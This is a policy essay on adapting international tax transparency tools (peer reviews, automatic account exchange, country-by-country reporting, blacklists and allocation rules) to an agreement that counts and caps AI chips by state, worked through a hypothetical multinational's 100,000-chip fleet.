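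A temporary compute agreement would also need to stay in force if no permanent treaty followed, unlike the 2021 truce. Otherwise, a state that preferred no limit could end the limit by refusing to ratify the treaty. The parties could keep counting each chip toward its host state until they agreed on a replacement.

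## Peer review, information exchange and blacklists

The other parties must know that a chip exists, whichever state it counts toward, and often only the host state can tell them. Tax authorities have long had the same difficulty with foreign bank accounts. If a resident of State A keeps money in State C, A can tax the interest only if the resident declares it or somebody in C reports it. Until the financial crisis, many governments with strict bank secrecy refused to help. Since 2009, other governments have pressed them to help through information-exchange agreements, peer reviews and blacklists.

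### What the Global Forum checks

The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes runs the peer reviews, which cover two main standards. The Forum had 173 members in June 2026, according to the OECD's *Scope, methodology and cumulative progress in the first round* (2026).

Under *exchange on request*, A asks C about a particular taxpayer and must show that the information is "foreseeably relevant" to A's taxes. A cannot ask for a list of all its residents with accounts in C. In 2024 governments asked about at least 32,000 taxpayers, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025).

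*Automatic exchange* follows the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which the OECD published in 2014. Banks and other financial institutions identify accounts that belong to foreign residents and report the balances and income to their own tax authority every year. That authority sends the data to each holder's state of residence, so that state learns about accounts it had no reason to suspect. In 2024 governments exchanged data on 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion.

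A compute agreement that relied on requests would leave a large gap, because A could ask C about a data centre only if A already knew the data centre existed.

### How a review works

A full review of exchange on request covers ten elements. Reviewers first examine whether the law requires companies and banks to keep records of owners, accounts and transactions, whether the tax authority can legally obtain those records, and whether treaties let it send them abroad. They grade each legal element as in place, in place but needing improvement, or not in place. They then examine practice, including how quickly and completely the authority answers requests. Finally, they rate each element and the jurisdiction as a whole on a four-level scale from "Compliant" to "Non-Compliant".

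Some jurisdictions have too little practice in exchanging information for reviewers to judge. Guinea, Montserrat and Niue received reviews of only their laws in April 2026, according to the OECD's *Global Forum releases new peer reviews on transparency and exchange of information* (2026).

Automatic exchange has separate reviews of law and practice. The table combines the latest results for exchange on request (OECD, *Cook Islands, Namibia and Tanzania receive positive ratings on transparency*, 2026) and automatic exchange (OECD, *Peer reviews of the effectiveness of implementation of the AEOI Standard*, 2025).

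| Review | Jurisdictions | Good | Middling | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange on request | 135 | 91% compliant or largely compliant | 6% partially compliant | 3% non-compliant |
| Automatic exchange, law | 118 | 62% in place | 35% in place but needing improvement | 3% not in place |
| Automatic exchange, practice | 108 | 63% on track | 18% partially compliant | 19% non-compliant |

The reviews have changed laws. Governments have dealt with 735 of the 966 recommendations that reviewers made on the legal frameworks for automatic exchange. Practice is weaker. The Bahamas, Belize and Costa Rica received the top grade for their laws and the bottom rating for practice. Jurisdictions with that rating generally sent data every year but could not fully check whether their banks had reported every account correctly. Most of the practice ratings date from 2022, so some of these jurisdictions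 may have improved since.

The Global Forum now follows up its reviews of exchange of information on request through "enhanced monitoring". Each reviewed jurisdiction assesses its own progress, other members comment on how it has answered their requests, and the Global Forum's staff compare the two accounts. A panel of eleven experts advises on difficult cases. By June 2026 the Global Forum had finished this process for 39 jurisdictions, which had answered 84% of more than 18,000 requests within six months, according to the OECD's *New Global Forum report highlights global progress on transparency* (2026).

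The Global Forum can lower a rating if a jurisdiction persistently fails to improve, but it treats this as a last resort and has not done so for any of the 39. It has exempted Russia from the monitoring. A jurisdiction that wants a better rating must request a new in-depth review, which normally includes a visit.

These reviews are too infrequent for chips. The last full review of the United States, in 2018, examined requests from 2014 to 2016, according to the OECD (2026). The example group would have replaced its whole fleet over a gap that long.

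### Country-by-country reports

Account data help governments tax individuals. For multinationals, Action 13 of the BEPS project introduced the *country-by-country report*. A group with annual revenue of at least €750 million files one each year, normally with the tax authority in its parent's state. That authority sends the report to any other state where the group has a company or permanent establishment, if the two states have an exchange arrangement. The United States has arrangements in operation with 53 countries, according to Orbitax's *U.S. IRS Reviews CbC Report Exchange Status with No Changes* (2026).

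A multinational group's country-by-country report has a line for each tax jurisdiction, giving revenue from outsiders and from other group companies, profit before tax, tax paid and tax accrued, capital, accumulated earnings, number of employees, and tangible assets other than cash. It also lists the group's companies and their main activities. Tax officials may use the report to choose which groups to audit, but may not calculate a tax bill from it. They must keep it confidential, although the European Union and Australia also require some large groups to publish similar figures.

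The table shows the main entries for the example group if the parent signs all customer contracts and the chips are the only tangible assets. The last two rows show what a *chip-by-country report* could add.

| | State A | State B | State C | State D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from outsiders | €40 billion | €0 | €0 | No line |
| Revenue from group companies | €0 | €4 billion | €2.3 billion | No line |
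| Profit before tax | €9.7 billion | €2 billion | €0.3 billion | No line |
| Share of employees | 80% | 5% | 15% | No line |
| Tangible assets | €0 | €7 billion | €0 | No line |
| **Chips located there** | 40,000 | 0 | 60,000 | 0 |
| **Chip-hours used there** | 30% | 0% | 20% | 50% |

The ordinary report would put all the group's equipment in B, where its owner is resident. It would have no line for D because the group has no company there. Total revenue would be €46.3 billion, although customers paid only €40 billion, because the total includes payments within the group.

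Other faults do not show up in this example. In the early years, some groups counted dividends from their own subsidiaries as profit, so the same profit could appear twice. Groups may also choose whether to count certain contractors as employees, which makes the staff figures hard to compare.

A chip-by-country report would need to list chips by type and site, along with their owner, operator and largest customers. It should also explain any change since the previous report:

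Chips at year end = chips at start + arrivals − departures − chips scrapped

Every departure of chips from one state should match an arrival in another. If C reported that 5,000 chips had left for B and B reported no arrivals, inspectors would know before visiting either state that one of the two reports was wrong.

The reliability of reporting also depends on who files the report. The CRS relies on banks, which usually have less to gain from hiding an account than its owner does. A data centre operator often belongs to the same group as the chips' owner, which makes its reports less reliable than a bank's. Chipmakers and electricity suppliers would be closer equivalents to banks.

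Governments would also worry about leaks, since a list of chips by site could help spies or saboteurs. Under the CRS, a government must pass a review of its confidentiality safeguards before it receives data. Curaçao suspended its exchanges while it reviewed its safeguards, according to the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025). A compute agreement could make national totals public and restrict site details to inspectors.

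### The EU blacklist

The Global Forum itself imposes no penalties, but the European Union does through its list of non-cooperative jurisdictions, first published in December 2017 with seventeen entries. A group of member-state officials assesses countries outside the EU on tax transparency, fair taxation and measures against profit shifting. A country that falls short but promises reform goes on a *grey list* while the officials monitor its progress. Finance ministers update both lists at least twice a year.

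After the update of 9 October 2026, the EU blacklist contained American Samoa, Anguilla, Guam, Palau, Russia, the Turks and Caicos Islands, the US Virgin Islands and Vanuatu, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes updated* (2026). Panama and Vietnam moved from the blacklist to the grey list, joining the British Virgin Islands, Brunei, Eswatini, Greenland, Jordan, Montenegro, Morocco and Türkiye. Belize left the grey list after the Global Forum rated it "Largely Compliant" in April.

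Blacklisted jurisdictions cannot receive money from the European Fund for Sustainable Development. In 2019 finance ministers also recommended that each member state adopt at least one of four tax measures:

- refusing deductions for payments to companies in a listed jurisdiction
- charging higher withholding taxes
- taxing the profits of subsidiaries there
- limiting the tax exemption for dividends from there

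These measures cost the most where European companies do a lot of business with the listed jurisdiction. For Palau or Guam, the damage to reputation may matter more.

Critics say that the EU spares powerful states. It does not assess its own members, and seven of the eight jurisdictions on its list are small islands. Three of those are American territories, although the United States itself is not listed. The eighth jurisdiction is Russia, which shows that size alone does not protect a country, but Russia was already under heavy EU sanctions over its war in Ukraine.

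Türkiye's case is harder to defend. It does not automatically exchange account data with one EU member state, although EU ministers have asked it since 2021 to do so with all of them. In February, the Council of the EU (2026) cited ten earlier sets of conclusions on the subject and called this exchange a condition for meeting the transparency criterion. Türkiye was still on the grey list in October.

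### The United States outside the standard

The United States began the move to automatic exchange in 2010 with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans. It then signed agreements with other governments under which it sends some data in return. In them, it acknowledges that the exchange should become equal, but it has not joined the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which would require it to collect and send more.

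In 2018 the Global Forum reported that every jurisdiction it had asked to commit to the standard had done so except the United States. Knobel objects in *The US can be blacklisted under the OECD's new rules* that the OECD's blacklist criterion covered only jurisdictions that had promised automatic exchange and then failed to deliver it, so a country that never promised could not breach it. The EU has concluded that the United States meets its conditions on information exchange.

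The ratings for exchange on request have drawn similar complaints. The Tax Justice Network's *OECD stretches the truth to give the US a better transparency rating* (2018) compares the United States, which was rated "Largely Compliant" overall with full compliance on five of the ten elements, with Ghana, which was rated only "Partially Compliant" with full compliance on eight. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Ghana was non-compliant on one element and the United States on none.

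The American weak point was information about who really owns companies. In 2011 reviewers noted that, for some single-owner limited liability companies, nobody in the United States might know who the owner was. In June 2026 the OECD was still asking for accurate, up-to-date ownership information, according to Bloomberg Law's *OECD Asks US for Progress on Beneficial Ownership Information* (2026).

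### Where the money went

In April 2009 the G20 threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least twelve information-exchange treaties. Within five days all of them had promised to do so, and they signed more than 300 by the end of the year. But almost a third of the treaties that havens signed that year were with other havens, and these did not help the countries losing tax.

*The End of Bank Secrecy* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) tested the effect with confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements. The data covered deposits by each country's residents in each of thirteen havens, quarterly from late 2003 to mid-2011. It compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty with pairs that did not, controlling for lasting differences between the pairs and for events that affected all of them, such as the financial crisis.

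A treaty between a haven and another country reduced that country's deposits in the haven by about 11%. If tax evaders held half of those deposits, and the rest belonged to companies that the treaties did not affect, the evaders' deposits fell by about 22%. Total deposits in havens nevertheless stayed at about $2.7 trillion, because money moved to havens that had no treaty with the depositor's country. Deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the OECD standard, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed nineteen. A haven could therefore attract deposits by signing as few useful treaties as possible, and Johannesen and Zucman concluded that one multilateral agreement would work better than many bilateral ones.

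The CRS came much closer to that. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2018), in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard*, compared deposits in havens with deposits in other countries from late 2014 to late 2017. After havens passed laws to apply the standard, their deposits fell by 11.9%, or about $46 billion, relative to the other countries. After the standard took effect, deposits in the United States rose by 10.9%, or about $60 billion, relative to other non-haven countries. Because these figures are totals, they do not prove that the same people moved their money from havens to the United States, but the timing is consistent with that.

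Other studies also find that automatic exchange moves money out of havens. *Hidden Treasures* (Beer, Coelho and Leduc, 2019) uses data from 1995 to 2018 and estimates that automatic exchange reduced foreign deposits in offshore centres by an average of 25%, much more than exchange on request did. *Lost in Information* (Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues, 2024) examines bank transfers to Norway and finds that significantly more cash came back from havens after the CRS began.

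Some of the wealth became harder to see. *Automatic for the tax people* (Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz, 2024) found that households moved deposits to havens outside the system. Financial companies' deposits between havens also grew, which suggests that more people were hiding behind chains of shell companies. Casi and colleagues cite research on FATCA that found a shift into property and art, which banks do not report.

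Governments are now extending information exchange to crypto-assets and foreign property. By December 2025, 75 jurisdictions had committed to start exchanging data on crypto-assets in 2027. That month, 26 jurisdictions said they intended to exchange data on foreign property (Zagaris 2025, *26 Jurisdictions Agree to Implement International Transparency Framework on Real Estate*).

Estimates of how far hidden wealth has fallen vary widely. *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) found that households' offshore wealth has been broadly stable relative to world GDP since 2001, though less of it is now in Switzerland and more in Asia, Britain and the United States. *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) puts offshore wealth at about 7% of households' net financial wealth.

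But people can declare offshore wealth and pay tax on it, so the untaxed part may have fallen even if the total has not. According to an EUobserver article on an EU Tax Observatory report, it fell from 9% of world GDP before 2015 to between 3% and 4%. Using scenarios by Zucman and his co-authors, Oxfam (2026) puts untaxed offshore wealth at $3.55 trillion in 2024. The Tax Justice Network's *State of Tax Justice 2025 Methodology Offshore Tax Evasion* (2025) puts undeclared offshore wealth at about $13.6 trillion, almost four times as much. Nobody can observe untaxed wealth directly, so these figures depend heavily on assumptions about how much people declare. The deposit studies make a substantial fall plausible, but its size is uncertain.

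### A host that does not report its chips

Suppose C joins a compute agreement and declares only 30,000 of its 60,000 chips. Reviewers could first check whether C's law requires operators to register chips, lets officials enter data centres and punishes false reports. They could then visit a sample of sites, compare serial numbers with chipmakers' sales records and check electricity use, as verification proposals suggest.

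The CRS reviews are a good reason to rate law and practice separately, since C could have an excellent statute and still fail to count half its chips. An overall rating would also be misleading if good marks on nine elements could outweigh an undeclared data centre. Reviewers could prevent this by capping the overall rating whenever the count was badly wrong.

If C did not correct its figures, the other parties could put it on a grey list with a deadline. Türkiye's case suggests the penalty should apply automatically when the deadline passes, because ministers can always find a reason to extend the deadline again.

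Cutting off chip supplies to C would work slowly. If the group replaced its chips every five years, it would need 12,000 new ones a year there. Without them, the number of chips in C would fall from 60,000 to 24,000 in three years, or more slowly if the group kept old chips running. Buyers in other states could resell chips to C, so the ban would have to cover resale.

A ban on cloud contracts could work within weeks. C's own customers use 20% of the group's chip-hours, the output of about 20,000 chips. If A and D prohibited their residents from buying computing performed in C, at least 40,000 of the chips there would have no customers. But the ban would do little against a government that wanted the chips for its own military or for training a national AI model.

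If C never joined, the group could avoid the agreement without moving any installed chips. It buys about 20,000 replacements a year, so it could add 60,000 chips in C in three years by sending them all there. This is slower than a bank transfer, and C would need new buildings and power stations that satellites could see. But C would gain investment by staying out, which is the same incentive that Johannesen and Zucman found among tax havens.

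Operators might also switch to hardware outside the agreement's definition, as tax evaders switched to property and art. If the agreement covered only chips above a certain performance, they could buy more chips just below that level. The OECD published the CRS in 2014 and finished its first major revision in 2023. Several generations of chips would be released in that time, so the parties would need to update a chip definition every year or two.

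A major power that stayed out would be a far bigger problem. Without the United States, the agreement would cover less than half of the world's data centre capacity. Neither sanction would have much force, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips and sell much of the world's cloud computing. A backstop like Pillar Two's, which would attribute undeclared chips to the parent company's state, would also fail if that state were the United States.

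The United States might still demand data from others, as it did under FATCA. If A were the United States, it could make chip exports to C conditional on reports about the 60,000 chips there while telling C nothing about the 40,000 at home. The other parties could refuse to share their reports until A provided its own on the same terms, but A could get much of that information from American chipmakers and cloud companies.

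A ban on cloud contracts would affect China less if most of its data centres' customers were domestic, and American export controls already restrict its supply of advanced chips. The other parties could estimate China's total compute from satellite images, power use and chip production, but they would have no right to inspect the sites and correct the estimate.

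## One fleet of chips under every rule, and where profit and compute differ

After inspectors find the example group's 100,000 chips, they still need a rule for assigning the chips to states. The table applies five rules to the same fleet and names the closest tax rule for each.

| Chips count by | Closest tax rule | State A | State B | State C | State D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Place of business, in the permanent establishment test | 40,000 | 0 | 60,000 | 0 |
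| Legal owner | Separate taxation of each company | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultimate parent | Income inclusion rule in Pillar Two | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Customer | Amount A | 30,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Property, payroll and sales equally | Formulary apportionment | 50,000 | 1,667 | 31,667 | 16,667 |

Every row adds up to 100,000, apart from rounding, so any of the five rules would count each chip exactly once if all four states used it. The control test from transfer pricing would give the same result here as the parent test, because staff in A make the decisions.

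The choice of rule can determine whether the fleet is lawful. Suppose each state has a cap of 50,000 chips. C is 10,000 over if chips count by location, B is 50,000 over if they count by owner, and A is 50,000 over if they count by parent. If they count by customer or by the three factors, no state is over.

### Changing one fact at a time

The group could alter some of these counts cheaply. Each row below starts from the original facts and makes a single change.

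| Change | Counts that move | Cost to the group |
|---|---|---|
| A new subsidiary in D buys all the chips from the one in B | Owner: B falls to 0, D rises to 100,000 | Mostly legal fees |
| The group shifts work from C to A | None of the five | Very little |
| Customers in A who pay €4 billion a year switch to a reseller in D | Customer: A falls to 20,000, D rises to 60,000. Three factors: A falls to 46,667, D rises to 20,000 | €80 million a year if the reseller keeps 2% |
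| The group moves 10,000 chips from C to A | Location: A and C have 50,000 each. Three factors: A rises to 53,333, C falls to 28,333 | A new site, plus about €330 million in lost revenue for each month the chips are idle |

The reseller changes the count only if the provider does not have to trace the final customers. None of the four changes affects the count by ultimate parent. To change that count, the group would need a new parent company in another state, which usually requires a shareholder vote and may trigger a large tax bill.

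The new site would also need time to get power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. It estimates that a typical large project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Each year of delay costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost it $441 million, and losing typical state tax incentives would cost it $338 million.

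These estimates depend on many assumptions, but they suggest that operators would rather pay fairly high taxes or power prices than accept a long delay. A cap that made an operator wait a year for permission in C could therefore push new chips elsewhere more effectively than a tax in C, though the chips already there would probably stay.

### The same rules applied to the world's chips

For the United States, several of these rules would give similar results. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute was in the United States in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of that year, up from 63% in early 2024. The five leading developers whose compute use Epoch AI tracks also all have American parents, although some of the estimates of their use span wide ranges.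 Google DeepMind, for example, may have been using anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

The 75% is well above the 54% used by Richardson and colleagues, which comes from a survey of large cloud data centres of every kind. If we combine the 75% with their figure of 56% for the share of AI data centres abroad that have American operators, the United States could claim 89% of the world's AI compute by territory or nationality (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.56). About 14% of the world's AI compute, the part American operators run abroad, would be open to two claims. These figures come from different years and sources, so the result is only a rough guide.

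Most other states would have little or nothing to count by location. A survey reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* found 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. Only 132 of these regions had AI chips. They were spread across 33 countries, 24 of which had the equipment to train models. Government support for a project also does not establish who owns it. Nvidia attributes about 15% of its 2025 AI sales to government-backed "sovereign AI" projects, but Epoch AI notes that companies seem to own most of them.

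The rules give the most different results for China and its neighbours. Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their most advanced models on chips leased from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times investigation reported by Tom's Hardware. Those chips would count towards Singapore and Malaysia under a rule based on location, but towards China under a rule based on the customer's parent company.

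ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would add another state. Aolani Cloud is to buy the 36,000 chips from Aivres, a server assembler, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). They would count toward Malaysia by location, China by customer, and possibly the Cayman Islands by ultimate parent, since Aolani's holding company is there. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that Chinese companies could also legally rent chips from clouds in the United States. Those chips would count toward the United States by location and ownership, and toward China only by use.

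### Measuring profit and counting chips

Profit is an accounting figure, and the affiliate's €0.3 billion depends on the mark-up that the group chose. Changing that mark-up, or any other price, would not change the number of chips in C.

The parties would still have to agree on a unit, because chips differ in performance. Epoch AI converts them to H100 equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit calculations each can do per second. One of Google's TPUv7 chips equals about 2.3 H100s. If half the chips in C were TPUv7s and the rest of the fleet were H100s, C would have 99,000 H100 equivalents and A 40,000, which would raise C's share from 60% to 71%. Epoch AI uses 16-bit performance for chips that cannot do 8-bit calculations, so even a careful conversion involves a judgement that favours some chips over others.

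Sales records would not be enough for a national count. Epoch AI mostly relies on the revenue that chipmakers report, and a chipmaker may record a sale when it delivers to a server assembler, weeks or months before anyone switches the chips on. The ownership estimates don't show where the chips are, and smuggled chips need a separate estimate. Inspectors would have to visit sites, but they and the operator would be counting the same chips.

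### Half the profit and half a cluster

Dividing a profit between states doesn't reduce its total value. If A and C each receive half of a €2 billion profit to tax, each can tax €1 billion. But if an operator splits a cluster across distant sites, it may become much less useful for training, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connections between sites are slower than those inside a building. Ten separate sites with 5,000 chips each might work as well as one site with 50,000 for answering customers' questions, but much worse for training a large model.

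An agreement that divided chips by formula would therefore divide the chip count but not the ability to use the chips. The three-factor formula assigns 16,667 chips to D, but D cannot use them as a cluster of that size, and the group can still train a model on all 60,000 chips in C.

A limit on each state can also fail to restrict a cluster that crosses a border. If the group connected its sites in A and C closely enough, it could use all 100,000 chips for one job while both states stayed under a cap of 60,000. The November 2026 export rule avoids this gap by counting linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster advise operators to consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese-owned customers from the rest. A compute agreement could likewise set two limits, one on the chips in each state and another on the chips in each linked cluster, even if the cluster spans several states.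 With a cluster limit of 80,000, the group would have to leave its sites in A and C unconnected or disconnect 20,000 chips.

### Chips and chip-hours

Profit is a flow, measured over a year, whereas a fleet of chips is a stock. A formula can combine flows and stocks because it converts both to percentages, but whoever sets a cap has to choose a unit.

The 60,000 chips in C could supply at most 525.6 million chip-hours a year, but in practice they would do less useful work. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes a data centre's theoretical capacity from its *operational* compute and its *delivered* compute. It uses an illustrative figure of 40% of capacity for operational compute when running AI models, and slow memory can reduce delivered compute further. At 40%, the chips in C would supply the equivalent of about 210 million full chip-hours.

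If C allowed the group exactly that many chip-hours a year, the group could run all 60,000 chips at full capacity for 146 days and then switch them off. The allowance would limit the total amount of computing but not its speed, and 146 days is long enough for a large training run. A cap on installed chips would limit the speed, but the group could still run those chips all year. An agreement meant to prevent very large training runs would need to limit either the number of installed chips or the chip-hours used over a period much shorter than a year.

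Flows are also easier to shift than stocks. Suppose on average 80% of the chips in each state are busy, or 32,000 in A and 48,000 in C. If the group moved the work of 8,000 chips from C to A, each state would have 40,000 busy chips. C's share of the chip-hours would fall from 60% to 50%, though its stock of chips would not change. The group could do this within hours and reverse it after the reporting date. The main drawbacks would be extra network traffic and slower responses for some users in C. To check a flow, inspectors would need usage logs for the whole period, while they could check a stock by visiting on a few unannounced dates.

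A rule based on who uses the chips must also track changes of customer. The American export rule partly does this. According to Morrison Foerster, it can apply when a data centre starts selling to Chinese-owned customers after the chips have arrived, even if the current holder was not involved in the original export. Data centres that already provided such customers with significant computing have 90 days from the rule's start to obtain a licence.

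### Late corrections and the cost of a mistake

A tax authority that wins its case after ten years can still collect the money with interest, but a compute agreement has no equivalent remedy. If the group trained a model in C on 20,000 more chips than the limit allowed, C could later give up 20,000 chips, but the group would still have the model and could copy it to other countries.

The quantities in dispute would also change quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025. The average transfer pricing dispute between two governments takes more than two years. By the time arbitrators had decided which state to attribute the chips of late 2023 to, those chips would have been a small part of the fleet.

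Mistakes in a chip count could be dangerous as well as expensive. Epoch AI says 1 million H100 equivalents could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. If "dozens" means at least 24, one such run needs no more than about 42,000 H100 equivalents, so the 60,000 chips in C would be enough for at least one run that no state had counted.

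Under a security limit, missing a chip is usually worse than counting it twice, so drafters might prefer a rule that sometimes overcounts. They could not overcount as far as the total of 310,000 in the first section, because governments would not join an agreement that used up their allowances so quickly.

The importance of the chips a rule fails to count depends on what the parties fear. The Carnegie Endowment argues that rented cloud computing is more than enough for training the most advanced models and analysing intelligence, but that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions may require physical access to chips. Counting chips by location would miss a foreign customer's training run, while counting them by customer could miss a state that seized the chips on its territory in a war.

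### Matching the rule to its purpose

No single connection between compute and a state suits every kind of agreement. A cap needs a state that can physically stop the computing, a reporting duty needs one that can compel the company to report, and a scheme for sharing benefits may depend more on who uses the chips.

| Purpose | Most useful connection | Result for the example group |
|---|---|---|
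| Cap on chips | Physical control by the host state | A 40,000, C 60,000 |
| Reporting duty | Legal power over the operator or its parent, as well as location | A reports 100,000, C reports 60,000 |
| Denying compute to a particular state | Use, traced to the customer's parent | Depends on who the customers are |
| Share of benefits | Use, or a mix of use and location | With equal weights: A 35,000, C 40,000, D 25,000 |

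For a cap, the host state has the best claim because it controls the site. Under a count by parent, A would still have to count the 60,000 chips in C even if C took over the data centre.

Overlap is useful in a reporting duty because if A and C both report the chips in C, inspectors can remove duplicates by serial number and investigate any chip that appears on only one list. Home states have legal tools to require such reports. Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China already have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. In their sample of data centres outside the United States, foreign companies operated about 53% by investment value, while confirmed domestic operators accounted for only 11%. Reports from home states would therefore cover much of what host states might leave out. Richardson and colleagues expect home governments would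 have to negotiate such claims with host states, as they have done over access to data.

A test meant to keep compute from a particular state has to be based on the customer. Nvidia has reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). This loose limit resembles the sales factor in a tax formula. If revenue per chip were the same for all customers, a provider with 100,000 chips could use 49,000 of them for Chinese customers, more than sixty times the threshold in the American export rule. It could also serve more Chinese customers each time it sold more to others. A fixed limit on computing per customer would avoid both problems.

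Sharing benefits by use would favor states whose residents already buy a lot of computing, such as D, which supplies half the group's revenue. It would do little for a poor country with few customers, although helping such countries may be the reason for sharing. If so, population or income would be a better basis than any connection to chips.

One agreement could both cap compute and share benefits, and using the same chip count for both would partly offset the incentive to hide chips. If C taxes the affiliate's €0.3 billion profit at 25%, it collects €75 million, or €1,250 for each of the 60,000 chips. A yearly payment above €1,250 per declared chip would be worth more to C's treasury than the tax on an undeclared one. The payment might not be enough to make C declare its chips if it also wanted them for jobs or military use, and it would reward states for attracting data centres up to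 the cap.

### Borrowing the tax model for other technology

In *The International Tax Regulatory Approach as a Model for Platform Content Moderation*, the tax scholar Carlo Garbarino treats international tax regulation as a model for the rules online platforms use to remove or restrict content. He starts from a similarity between capital and information. Companies can route both through whichever state has the weakest rules, and a state that relies on territorial jurisdiction cannot easily reach either.

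Garbarino concludes that each home state should apply a minimum standard to its own companies' worldwide operations, which in tax would be a minimum rate on global profits. He calls this a *dominant strategy*, the game-theory term for a choice that is best whatever the other players do, because the home state collects the tax regardless of what host states charge. He would begin with a small group of states instead of seeking agreement among more than 130 on very detailed rules. This approach, known as *minilateralism*, means working with the smallest number of countries that can have the largest effect on a problem.

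He also sees limits to the comparison. Content rules have to protect free speech, and regulators must judge what a message means to apply them, whereas tax officials need only measure the profit. Each item of income should also be taxed exactly once, so the matter is settled when the home state has collected its tax, but several states' content rules may continue to overlap.

On these points, compute resembles tax more than content does. Inspectors can count a chip without judging any speech, and the parties can aim to count it exactly once. But Garbarino's case for relying on home states depends on profit having no real location, and chips have one. The dominant strategy he describes also works because the home state gains revenue, whereas under a cap it would gain nothing by counting its companies' foreign chips.

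The minimum tax has since supported part of his argument, because dozens of governments adopted it without waiting for a treaty. But much of the tax now depends on top-up taxes in low-tax states, and companies from the United States, the most important home state, have an exemption.

The case for a small group is stronger in compute than in tax, because five companies with the same home state own 71% of the world's AI chips. An agreement between the United States, China and the main chipmaking states could cover most of the supply. Garbarino acknowledges that developing countries may see a small group as a club of the powerful, but answers that they would keep their own right to tax. That answer would not satisfy them under a compute limit, because the group's members might decide how many chips a state outside it could buy.
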